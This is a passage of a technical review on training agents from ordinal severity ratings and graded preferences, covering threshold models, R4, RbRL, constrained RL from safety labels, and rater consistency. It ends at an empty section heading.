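A threshold model assumes that a rater privately judges how bad something was, as a number on a continuous scale, and then reports the category that contains that number. The judgment varies between occasions, even for the same harm. Such models are well established in statistics. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites Peter McCullagh's 1980 article *Regression models for ordinal data* and gives severity levels (mild, moderate, severe) as a typical application.

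Let s be the average score of a harm, ζ₁ the threshold between none and mild, and ζ₂ the threshold between mild and severe. If the variation follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails, the probability that the rater picks category k or a milder one is

P(category k or milder) = σ(ζₖ − s), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2 and a stained rug has a score of 1. The probability of "none" is σ(−1) = 0.27. The probability of "none" or "mild" is σ(1) = 0.73, so "mild" has probability 0.46 and "severe" has probability 0.27. A broken window with a score of 4 gets the label "severe" with probability 0.88.

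In training, a network predicts the score, and the algorithm adjusts the network and the thresholds together to make the raters' labels as probable as possible. The thresholds don't depend directly on how common each label is, so if severe clips become rarer, the same thresholds still fit and the stained rug still has a 27% chance of being labeled "severe".

### Distances measured in rater noise

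In a threshold model, the distances between scores come from the rater's inconsistency. The rater calls the rug "severe" 27% of the time and the window 88%. The log-odds are −1 and 2, so the model places the two harms 3 units apart. The unit is set by the rater's noise, which always has a standard deviation of about 1.8 units. For a rater who saw the harms the same way but with half as much noise, the distance would be 6.

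These distances don't measure badness, because two harms that nobody confuses may differ slightly or enormously in how bad they are. Suppose every object has a price tag and the rater calls any loss above $10.50 severe. The rater will always give a broken $10 plate one label and give both a broken $11 plate and a $10,000 fire the other, so we can't tell from the labels whether the $11 plate or the fire is further from the $10 plate.

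A program that fits the model will produce a distance anyway. If the rater always calls the rug mild, multiplying the score and thresholds by 10 improves the fit, because the probability of "mild" rises from 0.46 to 0.9999. Multiplying by 100 improves it again. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the scores and thresholds put every training example in its correct category, so there is no best finite scale. They fix the problem by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. Without the penalty, their thresholds kept growing throughout training. The thresholds settled quickly with λ = 1 and later, after several jumps, with λ = 0.1. For a perfectly consistent rater, the scale therefore depends on the designer's choice of λ.

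An inconsistent rater provides more information, but distances on the fitted scale are comparable only if the noise is equally large for all harms, which it may not be. A rater might judge a $20 loss to within a few dollars and a $2,000 loss to within a few hundred. If errors grow in proportion to the harm, the score behaves like a logarithm, so losses of $10, $100 and $1,000 get evenly spaced scores. An agent that took the $10 loss as its zero point would then treat the $1,000 loss as twice as bad as the $100 loss, although the extra losses are $990 and $90, a ratio of 11.

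The zero point is itself a choice, since adding 5 to every score and threshold leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

### Ranking one clip from each class

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor do without thresholds. Their method, R4, is short for Ranked Return Regression for Reinforcement Learning. The algorithm draws one clip at random from each rating class and ranks the clips by their predicted returns. It then compares the ranks with the ratings:

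L = (1/n) · Σ (rank of clip i − rating of clip i)²

Ranks and ratings both run from 0 (worst) to n − 1 (best), where n is the number of classes. In the paper's example, three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the network's returns give them ranks of 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. If the ratings stand for mild, harmless and severe, the network has ranked the harmless clip correctly and swapped the other two.

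Ordinary ranks are unsuitable for training because they change in jumps. A small improvement in the network usually leaves them unchanged, so they don't show which way to adjust the rewards. R4 replaces them with soft ranks, which change gradually. In the standard form of the ranking method, at the smoothing strength Kharyal and colleagues used, two clips whose returns differ by 0.4 have soft ranks of 0.3 and 0.7. The ranks become exactly 0 and 1 when the difference reaches 1, and widening the gap further doesn't change the loss.

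Drawing one clip per class also gives rare labels more weight. If 100 ratings include a single severe clip, that clip appears in every draw, so the severe class still affects training, whereas it might have little effect if every rating had equal weight. But if the rater gave that label by mistake, the mistake also appears in every draw.

### What the guarantee covers

Kharyal and colleagues prove a theorem about R4 under three assumptions:

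- The rater has a fixed reward function and applies it without error, so that each class covers its own range of returns.
- The network is able to represent that reward function.
- The soft ranks equal the true ranks.

A reward function then minimises the loss if and only if it gives every higher-rated clip a higher return than every lower-rated clip. A second theorem relaxes the third assumption by allowing each rank to be off by up to (√(2n) − 2)/(n − 2), which is about 0.45 with three classes and 0.29 with twelve.

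The paper calls the set of solutions complete and minimal, because it includes every reward function that fits the ratings and no others. This is a real advantage if the aim is to avoid ruling out the rater's true reward. For severity, however, it means that the ratio between harms stays open. Each of these sets of returns has a loss of zero:

| Severe clip | Mild clip | Harmless clip | Severity ratio |
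|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

An agent that must choose between three mild harms and one severe harm will choose the severe one under the first two reward functions and the three mild ones under the third. The paper points out that no other training objective could narrow the set of solutions without further assumptions. Changing the loss function alone therefore can't recover the severity ratio from the same ratings.

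Training still produces a single reward function, and other parts of the method influence which one. R4 adds a small penalty on large rewards. If each clip's return could vary freely, this penalty would favour the smallest returns that keep the classes apart, which for three classes are about −1, 0 and 1. The severity ratio would then be 2, regardless of the rater's opinion. This calculation may not hold for a real network, which shares its rewards across many clips and could learn different returns.

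The order of ratings can reveal more when clips contain several harms. Suppose a rater puts a clip with three stains in a better class than a clip with one broken window, and a clip with five stains in a worse class than the window. If harms add up, the window must be between three and five times as bad as a stain. Economists get the same kind of information by asking trade-off questions. But these ratings help only if raters judge a clip by its total harm and put the clips in different classes, since R4 never compares two clips with the same rating. Kharyal and colleagues did not test ratings of this kind.

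### When raters make mistakes

People don't apply a fixed reward function without error, so the paper also analyses noisy ratings. If μ is the average rating a clip would get, the expected squared error for that clip is

(rank − μ)² + variance of the rating

The network can't change the variance, so training moves the clip's rank towards μ. R4 can therefore recover the right order even if many individual ratings are wrong, as long as better clips get higher ratings on average.

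When ratings are noisy, though, the method no longer relies on order alone. Suppose the classes are numbered 0 for severe, 1 for mild and 2 for harmless. If clip A is rated "severe" 40% of the time and "harmless" 60% of the time, while clip B is always rated "mild", their averages are 1.2 and 1, so R4 is trained to rank A above B. If severe were numbered −2 instead, the classes would keep the same order, but A's average would be 0.4 and B would rank higher. The squared error treats the step from severe to mild as equal to the step from mild to harmless, an assumption that ordinal methods are supposed to avoid. This matters most when some raters overlook a serious harm.

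In a simulated pole-balancing task, Kharyal and colleagues moved a share of the ratings up or down by one class. R4 performed about as well with 80% of its ratings selected for this change as RbRL did with 10%. The difference is impressive, but the errors were always small, since the task had four classes and no rating moved from the worst to the best.

### How well the agents learned

The main simulated experiments measured performance with each task's built-in reward. In the offline experiments, the researchers collected clips in advance, rated them by dividing their true returns into four or six ranges, and used equal numbers from each range. They trained five agents per method. The table gives average final returns and p-values, which are the probabilities of a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Learning speed is the area under the learning curve.

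| Task | R4 | RbRL | p-value, final return | p-value, learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a robot arm | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Balancing a double pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.311 | 0.002 |
| Running (two-legged cheetah) | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

All the averages favour R4. According to the paper's text, R4 was significantly better on at least one of the two measures in every task, with p below 0.03, but the lowest p-value for the reaching task is 0.040. Since each task had two chances to show a difference, 0.025 would be a more suitable threshold, and only the other two tasks meet it.

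In the online experiments, the simulated rater judged clips while the agent was learning. These experiments compared R4 with RbRL and three preference-based methods on six tasks that involved standing, walking or running. Every method received the same number of answers, so the preference-based methods showed the rater twice as many clips. R4 had a significantly higher final return than all four other methods in four tasks. The paper also reports that R4 learned significantly faster than all four in three tasks, but its tables support this at its own significance threshold of 0.0125 in only one, a humanoid learning to stand. In that task, R4 averaged 537 and no other method averaged more than 31.

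Some of the p-values for final returns look too small. In one walking task, R4 had an average return of 737 and the next-best method 627, with standard deviations of 173 and 199. If these are standard deviations across five runs, the p-value should be about 0.4, but the reported value is 0.005. The test may have treated episodes from the same run as independent.

The researchers also measured how closely each learned reward's ranking of behaviour matched the true reward's, on a scale from −1 to 1. R4 scored highest in two of three tasks. In the third, a running task, R4 scored 0.60 and PEBBLE, a preference-based method, scored 0.88, yet R4's agent earned 748 and PEBBLE's earned 464. A reward that ranks behaviour more accurately overall evidently doesn't always train a better agent.

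### Eight people and their own scales

Kharyal and colleagues then collected ratings from eight people. Seven rated clips of the robot arm and six rated clips of a one-legged robot hopping forward. Each person rated 159 arm clips or 115 hopping clips, and the researchers drew 100 of these ratings at random for training.

Participants chose how many classes to use. They could skip a clip or extend the scale if they saw something worse than anything before, for example by giving a −1 after using 0 as the lowest rating. They used between 4 and 12 classes, averaging 6.2 for the arm and 6.6 for the hopper. Some classes contained a single clip, and participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns.

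An extendable scale would be useful for rating severity. A rater who has given a broken vase the lowest rating could add a lower class for a later fire, instead of giving both the same rating. R4 would learn that the fire is worse, but the new class would be only one step lower in the ranking, no matter how large the fire was.

R4 did better than RbRL with these ratings. Its agents averaged −27.7 against −44.6 on the reaching task and 1,410 against 724 on the hopping task. They also learned faster, and the p-value for each of these comparisons was below 0.006. Agents trained on simulated ratings did slightly better than those trained on human ratings.

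Participants rated their overall workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is the heaviest. The researchers introduced this survey after three people had finished, so at most five answered it. Seven of the eight participants had a background in computing or AI. The instructions also gave them an ordering of behaviours to follow. For the hopper, the order from worst to best was falling at once, standing briefly before falling, hopping once, and hopping several times. Someone judging damage around the house would have no such list, so ratings might well vary more. Neither task involved side effects.

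### "Slightly better" and "significantly better"

Companies that train language models also collect graded comparisons, in which an annotator calls one of two responses, for instance, "slightly better" or "significantly better". A reward model then learns to score individual responses, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two responses. The formula has no place for the strength of a preference. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that the most common practice is to keep only which response won and discard the rest.

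Developers who do use the strength of a preference have mostly adjusted the training loss by hand. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m from the difference in reward between the two responses, giving a loss of −ln σ(r_A − r_B − m) when A is preferred. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 2.13 with a margin of 3, so the margin makes training widen the gap much more. Lambert's example gets a margin of 3 by subtracting a quality rating of 2 from a rating of 5, which treats the ratings as cardinal. Meta removed the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

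Afsharrad and colleagues describe two other adjustments. One multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1, with stronger preferences getting more weight. The other replaces the annotator's answer with a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for weaker ones. The loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) equals that probability, which corresponds to reward differences of about 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. The strongest answer therefore represents a difference almost five times as large as the weakest, but this ratio comes from the probabilities the developers chose, not from anything the annotators reported.

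In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) interpret "slightly better" as a judgement that 75% of people would prefer the response. Their central assumption is that the answers, converted to numbers this way, average to the true share of people who prefer the response. Suppose 60% of people prefer A. If annotators may only choose a winner, 60% of the answers are 1 and the rest are 0. On a finer scale, 60% of annotators might answer "about equal" (0.5) and 40% "slightly better" (0.75). The average is 0.6 in both cases, but the variance falls from 0.24 to 0.015.

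Less noise should make learning easier, and Liu and colleagues prove that graded answers lower the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise. They compared two, three and five levels using labels simulated from an existing reward model, so the comparison doesn't show that people's answers satisfy the assumption.

Under this interpretation, the strength of a preference measures how much people agree. A response that everyone prefers because it has one fewer typo gets the same number as one that everyone prefers because it avoids a dangerous medical error. The threshold model has the same limitation with harms that nobody confuses with each other.

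### Thresholds learned from comparisons

Afsharrad and colleagues apply the threshold model to graded comparisons. The hidden score is the difference in reward between the two responses, and six thresholds divide it into seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". In the symmetric version, "A is slightly better than B" and "B is slightly better than A" have mirror-image thresholds, which leaves three to learn. The asymmetric version learns all six. A third version, the all-threshold loss, also learns six, but adds a penalty for each threshold that the score is on the wrong side of, so larger mistakes receive larger penalties.

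The researchers trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two datasets of human comparisons, then tested how often the reward models picked the better response on two benchmarks. Averaging all 12 results for each method gives:

| Method | Who sets the spacing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric thresholds | Learned | 71.1% |
| Weighted loss | Designer | 69.4% |
| Margin | Designer | 69.1% |
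| All-threshold loss | Learned | 68.0% |
| Asymmetric thresholds | Learned | 67.6% |
| Probabilities as labels | Designer | 66.8% |

The symmetric version had the best average, but it beat the best hand-adjusted method in only 7 of the 12 settings. The other two learned versions did worse on average than the margin and the weighted loss. Learning the spacing is therefore not enough to improve results, and the symmetry assumption seems to matter at least as much. The researchers used one random seed throughout, so it is hard to know how much of a two-point difference is chance.

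The symmetric version was better at predicting the strength of preferences. On 448 new comparisons, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When the researchers trained reward models with the hand-adjusted losses and fitted thresholds afterwards, the best model reached 16.1% and 48.7%. Reward models apparently need to learn from the levels during training to predict them well.

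The paper's result on the size of errors is also less convincing than it looks, because it depends on the scale of the rewards. The paper reports that when the reward model preferred the wrong response, the average error in reward was 87% smaller with symmetric thresholds than with the plain Bradley–Terry loss (0.50 against 3.83). But the penalty on the thresholds also keeps the rewards small, and the plain model had no such penalty. A model with smaller rewards will make smaller errors even if it is just as overconfident. A fair comparison would divide each model's errors by its typical difference in reward. The number of errors also fell, from 433 to 282, and the scale of the rewards doesn't affect that count.

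The researchers also moved every training label up or down one level at random. Accuracy on one benchmark hardly changed, at 84.6% compared with 84.3% for clean labels. They take this as evidence of robustness. It also suggests that the exact level contributes little to these scores, which depend only on which response is better.

A single score per response also hides disagreement, much as R4's average ratings do. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead trains a reward model to predict a probability for each of several quality levels, and reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. Applied to side effects, such a model could distinguish an action that is certainly mild from one that is probably harmless but possibly severe. The agent would still need a penalty for each level to choose between them.

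## Can a rating of a whole episode teach an agent to avoid one harmful act?

RbRL and R4 learn from ratings of whole clips, but an agent acts one step at a time. A severity label on an action identifies the act to avoid, whereas the algorithm has to work out which steps led to the rating of a segment or an episode (one complete attempt at a task). This problem, called credit assignment, is especially hard when "bad" may mean slow, clumsy or harmful.

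### One rating, several explanations

Suppose a person rates three trips by a household robot. The first takes ten steps and breaks nothing, and the person rates it "good". The second also breaks nothing but takes 20 steps, so it is "bad". The third takes ten steps along a side corridor and breaks a vase there, so it is "bad" too. If any return below −15 counts as bad, each of these reward functions fits all three ratings:

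| Learned rewards | Quick trip | Slow trip | Trip with broken vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step, and −6 more for breaking the vase | −10 | −20 | −16 |
| −1 per step, and −1,000 more for breaking the vase | −10 | −20 | −1,010 |
| −1 per step, but −2 per step in the side corridor | −10 | −20 | −20 |

With the first reward function, the robot will take up to five extra steps to avoid breaking a vase. With the second, it will take almost any detour. With the third, it will avoid the corridor even after someone has moved the vase, and it will break vases everywhere else.

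More ratings can rule out some explanations. If the robot walks down the corridor without breaking anything and is rated "good", the third reward function no longer fits. But if it breaks the vase every time it goes that way, no number of ratings can distinguish a penalty for using the corridor from a penalty for breaking the vase.

### Finding the step at fault

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) studies the simplest version of this problem. An evaluator calls a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. The probability that a segment is safe is then the product of the probabilities that its steps are safe. Fitting this product directly is unstable for long segments because the product shrinks towards zero. For example, a hundred steps that are each 90% likely to be safe give a product of about 0.00003.

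The researchers instead give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier. The best estimate of a step's safety is then

p(safe) = appearances in safe segments / appearances in all segments

The algorithm treats a step as unsafe if its estimate is below one half. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, a harmful step never appears in a safe segment, so its estimate is 0. Harmless steps can also be classed as unsafe. If the robot uses the corridor in 40 segments and breaks the vase in 30 of them, only 10 are safe, so ordinary corridor steps get an estimate of 0.25. More data may correct this error, but only single-step segments are certain to.

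In 7 of 11 simulated benchmark tasks, the method came within about 80% of the best run of an agent that knew the true safety costs. But Chirra and colleagues labelled whole episodes in only seven of the 11 tasks, those that limited the agent's position or speed. In the other four, the agent had to avoid small obstacles that it touched only briefly, and the researchers labelled every step. Learning not to break a vase is much more like these four tasks. The researchers also labelled single steps in their driving tests, because an untrained driver was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe.

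*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) makes the blame for a step depend on what came before it. Its network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the probability that the evaluator would still accept the episode. If nine steps have a factor of 0.999 and the vase-breaking step has 0.05, the product is about 0.05. Taking the negative logarithm of each factor gives penalties that can be added together, about 0.001 for each ordinary step and 3.0 for the vase-breaking step.

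The method can also use labels for parts of an episode. If the evaluator accepts the first 20 steps but rejects the first 40, the violation must have happened between steps 21 and 40. This assumes that nothing the agent does later can undo a violation, which wouldn't hold for a robot that spills water and then mops it up.

In the eight tasks in the paper's main results, TraCeS kept the average cost within the limit without access to the costs or the limit. It needed about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled trajectories per task, too many for one owner to provide. In a small trial, a person labelled whether a simulated cheetah fell over within 150 steps. With 100 labels per run, TraCeS avoided falls more often than Chirra and colleagues' method.

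These costs reflect the network's predicted probability that the evaluator will reject the episode, not the severity of the harm. If evaluators always reject episodes with stains or fires, both harms should get a cost close to the maximum, which the researchers set at 7 per step.

Other recent methods also use two categories. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, learn from trajectories labelled safe or unsafe. *OSIL* (2026) learns a cost from a set of trajectories marked "non-preferred". *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, labels a whole trajectory unsafe if a detector finds a hazard at any step. None of these methods learns from graded severity labels, though Low, Gong and Kumar suggest ordinal severity levels as future work.

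### Two scales instead of one

A designer can remove some of the ambiguity by asking two questions about each episode. A person might rate how well the robot did its task from 1 to 5, then label the worst damage none, mild or severe. The slow trip might get a 2 and "none", while the trip with the broken vase gets a 5 and "severe". The algorithm learns a reward from the first answer and a penalty from the second, so a low rating for slowness doesn't add to the penalty. The algorithm still has to find the step that did the damage, and the person has to answer twice as many questions.

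Keeping the task reward and safety signals separate doesn't guarantee fewer safety violations. Chirra and colleagues compared their method with two others that imitate good trajectories and avoid bad ones. One defined "good" by task reward and safety together, while the other defined it by safety alone and kept the task reward separate. In the seven tasks with the strictest safety limits, the method with separate signals had fewer violations than the combined one in two tasks, more in four and the same number in one. Both methods were given the task reward in advance, so the comparison only indirectly tests asking people two questions.

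Designers also have to combine the two signals eventually. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robots under a safety constraint, using separate networks to predict task success and collisions. *RefineDrive* (2026), which trains self-driving cars, gives unsafe trajectories a reward between 0 and 1 and safe ones a reward between 2 and 2.75, so a fast but dangerous drive always scores lower than a slow, safe one. Progress along the road earns a reward only if the trajectory is safe.

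RefineDrive grades unsafe trajectories with a formula instead of human ratings. The formula gives higher rewards for larger safety margins and later violations, neither of which necessarily means less damage. The mildest failure scores 1 below the lowest reward for a safe drive, and the worst scores 2 below it. These rewards imply that the worst failure is twice as severe as the mildest, just as penalties of 5 and 10 would.

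### When no single action is to blame

Sometimes no single step is to blame for a harm. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that splashes through puddles, which its user may tolerate occasionally but not throughout the journey. Such harms are called non-Markovian because they depend on earlier states and actions as well as the current ones.

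In the paper's box-pushing task, dirtying up to 25% of a rug is mild and dirtying more is severe. Suppose the rug has eight squares and the penalties are 5 for mild and 10 for severe. The first dirty square adds 5 to the penalty, the second adds nothing, the third adds another 5, and the rest add nothing, which no fixed penalty per square can reproduce.

The agent could keep count of the dirty squares, but designers often don't know in advance what it should count. Srivastava and colleagues therefore learn a finite state controller, which moves between a fixed number of nodes as it reads a trajectory and outputs a severity category at the end. In the driving task, one node might come to represent that the agent has already driven fast through several puddles.

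At each step, the controller receives a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the car is going fast and whether there is a puddle with pedestrians nearby, rather than the raw state. Designers choose these facts, so the controller can learn what to count only from features they thought of.

Nobody labels the nodes, so the algorithm infers them. It starts with random probabilities for moving between nodes, estimates which nodes the controller probably passed through on each labelled trajectory, updates the probabilities to match, and repeats. This is the expectation–maximisation algorithm, a standard way to fit models with unobserved variables.

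### Limits on frequency instead of penalties

The agent then plans with the controller's node as part of its state, which gives it a memory of the relevant history. It maximises the task reward subject to the slack and to a limit α on each severity category c:

Σₜ γᵗ · P(category c at step t) ≤ α_c

The user chooses how often each kind of harm may happen, instead of choosing penalties such as 5 and 10. The discount loosens the limit slightly, because harms recorded at the end of a long trip count for less. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 10% would allow about 13% of 30-step trips to end in severe harm.

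The tests used box-pushing and driving grids like those of Saisubramanian and colleagues, but the agent can now avoid dirtying the rug by wrapping the box, which costs as much as five moves. In the driving task, going fast through puddles for more than 25% of the route is mild, and doing so near pedestrians is severe. The researchers set the limits for both categories to zero and ran each policy 10,000 times:

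| Method | Box: mild | Box: severe | Driving: mild | Driving: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 2% | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| Task-first planning, 25% slack | 3% | 95% | 0% | 99% |
| Controller, 15% slack | No plan found | No plan found | 0% | 0% |
| Controller, 20% or 25% slack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The controller's results are excellent, but they don't show how much its memory helped, because task-first planning also failed in a simpler test where harm depended only on single actions. There it caused harm in 97% of box-pushing runs and all driving runs. According to Srivastava and colleagues, task-first planning can never wrap the box because it limits the loss at each step. The new method can use all its slack at once.

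In the main test, the limits on mild and severe harm were both zero, so the agent also had no reason to distinguish between them. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects*, a thesis on the same project, Srivastava (2023) tried looser limits, such as 10% for severe harm and 20% for mild. With the chosen controllers, the agent still avoided all harm, so it never had to trade mild harm against severe harm.

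After training on 75 examples for box-pushing and 300 for driving, the controllers classified trajectories with about 90% accuracy. These figures are probably a little optimistic because, according to the thesis, the algorithm ran ten times from random starting points and kept the controller with the best accuracy on the test set. The reported accuracy is also sometimes higher than the F1 score of every category, which is impossible for a single set of predictions because accuracy is a weighted average of those scores. In box-pushing, for example, the accuracy was 91.4% and the highest F1 score was 0.86.

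A fixed rule supplied the severity labels. In the driving task, mild harm depends on the share of the route spent in puddles, so a car that splashes through three puddles in ten steps could avoid the label by driving two more steps. Human raters would be unlikely to think the extra distance made the trip less harmful.

### After the first severe harm

In *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) also limit how often each severity category occurs, but they replace the controller with a neural network that can handle continuous movement. During training, their algorithm raises the penalty for a category while that kind of harm is too frequent and lowers it otherwise. The severity ratio therefore depends on the limits and the environment, and the penalty for mild harm can fall to zero if that harm is already below its limit.

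The simplest way to train this agent has the same credit problem as before. If the network predicts severe harm in a 50-step episode, the update makes all 50 actions less likely, including the harmless ones. The researchers instead use a model of the environment to trace the prediction back to individual actions, which they report works significantly better.

Both 2023 papers give each trajectory one label, typically for the worst harm in it. An agent that has already broken a window has no reason to avoid staining the rug, because the episode will be rated severe either way. The safety label in *Beyond Task Completion* has the same weakness because one hazard sets the safety score of the whole trajectory to zero. Asking raters to count the harms of each kind would restore the incentive but make rating slower.

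### Pushing away from whole classes of behaviour

The multi-level method of Wu and colleagues, also called RbRL2.0, doesn't try to find the step at fault. It pushes the policy away from the typical behaviour in each of the lower rating classes. For a single feature, such as the robot's position, the divergence between class i and the current behaviour is

Dᵢ = ½ · [σᵢ²/σ² + (μ − μᵢ)²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/σᵢ²)]

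Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of the feature in class i, and μ and σ are those of the agent's current behaviour. The squared term compares the averages, and the others compare the spreads. The weight on each divergence roughly halves from one class to the next.

How hard each class pushes on the agent's average depends on both its weight and its distance from that average. The push is the weight times (μ − μᵢ)/σ², so if σ is 1, a severe class at a distance of 1 pushes exactly as hard as a mild class with half the weight at a distance of 2. When the agent's average matches that of the severe class, this part of the push is zero, even though that is when the agent most needs to change.

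The method also averages over everything the agent did in the low-rated clips. If the robot breaks a vase in one step of a 50-step clip, that step contributes only 2% of the average, so the method mostly pushes the robot away from how it moved before and after breaking the vase.

This method did worse than the original RbRL in two comparisons, both of which used three rating classes. Wu and colleagues suggest that a few broad classes don't separate the different kinds of bad behaviour well enough. This may be right for those tasks, but in three of the six tasks the method helped more with three classes than with six. In the cheetah task, for example, the improvement was 60% with three classes and 29% with six. The researchers used the same weights in every task and didn't test alternatives.

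### Severe harms become rarer

All these methods need examples of severe harm. Srivastava's thesis notes that most research focuses on frequent side effects because data on them is easier to collect. In the thesis's own tests, an agent that ignored side effects caused severe harm in at least 95% of runs, so examples were plentiful. But severe harms in a home are usually rare and should become rarer as the robot improves.

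Severe clips become rarer as the robot improves, which weakens RbRL because its model is poor at predicting labels that raters seldom use. Suppose severe clips fall from 20% to 2% of the total and mild ones from 30% to 8%. With evenly spread returns and k = 10, the model's predicted probability that the worst clip is labelled severe falls from 73% to 43%, even though the clip is unchanged.

Training in small batches makes this worse. If 2% of clips are severe, about 27% of random batches of 64 contain none. An algorithm that rescales returns within each batch may then give a mildly harmful clip a 0, the value meant for severe clips. Including every label in every batch, as Luu and colleagues did, avoids this.

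R4 is less affected because it draws one clip from every class. But if the data contain only two severe clips, both of broken vases, the network may learn accidental details, such as avoiding red sofas because one stood beside each vase. The only severe clips may also come from early in training, when the robot was still clumsy, so the network could treat clumsiness as a sign of severe harm.

Another remedy is to move the boundaries between the labels. *RCG* (2025), a method for generating dangerous driving scenarios, calculates how much each driver's behaviour affected safety and sets the cut-offs so that "safe", "neutral" and "unsafe" are about equally common. The meaning of "unsafe" then depends on the data. If people rated a careful household robot this way, they would have to call about a third of its behaviour unsafe, even if it only left a few crumbs.

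Success is also hard to verify when the harm is rare. If no harm occurs in n independent episodes, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Srivastava and colleagues' tests included 10,000 runs without harm, which suggests a rate below 0.03% in those simulations. Showing that severe harm occurs less than once in 100,000 episodes would take about 300,000 episodes without any, far more than people could rate by hand.

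## How consistently do people rate severity, and how can a learner allow for error?

When severe harms are rare, an agent may have to learn about them from only a few labels, so one wrong label can greatly affect what it learns. Ratings vary for four main reasons. A person may rate the same behaviour differently on two occasions, or their standards may drift during a session. Two people may disagree about how bad something was, or they may agree on how bad it was but use the scale differently, with a lenient rater choosing "mild" and a strict one "severe".

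The longest record of people grading harm comes from medicine, where hospital staff classify incidents such as falls and wrong doses. Other evidence comes from ratings of robot performance and of harmful text and images. None of this evidence covers ratings of a robot's side effects, so applying the figures to those ratings is an inference.

### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, doctors who reviewed the same patient records agreed 92.9% of the time on whether avoidable harm had occurred. But they so rarely found harm that reviewers who assigned the labels at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed about 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

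κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the prison study, kappa was 0.12. Raters watching a careful household robot could likewise agree on almost every clip because they nearly always answer "none", yet still disagree about the few clips that may show a side effect.

### The same clip, rated twice

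In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tested how consistently people rate a robot. They showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. They did not tell the workers that the second hundred clips were identical to the first hundred. Half the workers rated each clip as good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10.

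| Type of rating | Average self-agreement |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% |

People therefore reversed almost a quarter of their good-or-bad judgements on a very simple task. Ratings on the longer scale look much less consistent if only exact matches count, but about as consistent if a two-point difference is allowed. Even with that allowance, random ratings would agree less often on the longer scale (40% of the time) than on the good-or-bad scale (50%), although people who use only part of the longer scale would agree more often by chance. A two-point difference can still matter, because a clip rated 4 and then 6 counts as consistent even though it has moved from the bad half of the scale to the good half.

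The two groups took almost the same time, about half an hour. Yu and colleagues also found no significant difference in how well the two kinds of rating correlated with the quantities that three learning algorithms try to estimate.

People also rate inconsistently outside robotics. When they rate the same films again, their ratings differ by a root-mean-square of about 0.56 to 0.82 points. Williams and Ashcroft (2009), in *Medication errors*, asked 40 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and pharmacy technicians to rate the severity of nine errors on two occasions, and found marked differences between the same person's ratings.

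Experts with detailed records can be more consistent. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, a team of experts reviewed the records of 25 patients twice, a year apart. For the events that the team identified both times, the kappas for cause, preventability and severity ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. These kappas cover only about 30 events and leave out those that the team identified only once. The kappa for whether an event had occurred at all was 0.74 when the same team repeated the review but only 0.24 between different reviewers.

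### Drift over a session

Drift moves ratings in one direction, whereas random inconsistency makes some too high and others too low. In the button-pressing study, 74 of the 90 workers changed their average rating between the two halves by more than 0.5 points on the long scale or 5 percentage points for good-or-bad ratings. Of these, 48 became more generous and 26 became harsher.

Some of this is probably chance. If a worker reverses 24 of 100 good-or-bad ratings at random, the average will move by more than 5 points about 30% of the time. By a stricter measure, which corrects for multiple tests, ratings differed significantly between the halves for 15 of 45 workers with good-or-bad ratings and 27 of 45 with the long scale.

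Drift could be especially harmful when an agent learns while people rate it. If raters get used to broken crockery and start to call it mild, the robot will seem from their labels to have improved. A designer can check for this by showing some early clips again, as Yu and colleagues did. However, they repeated each clip only once within half an hour, so they didn't measure drift over weeks.

### Different people, different labels

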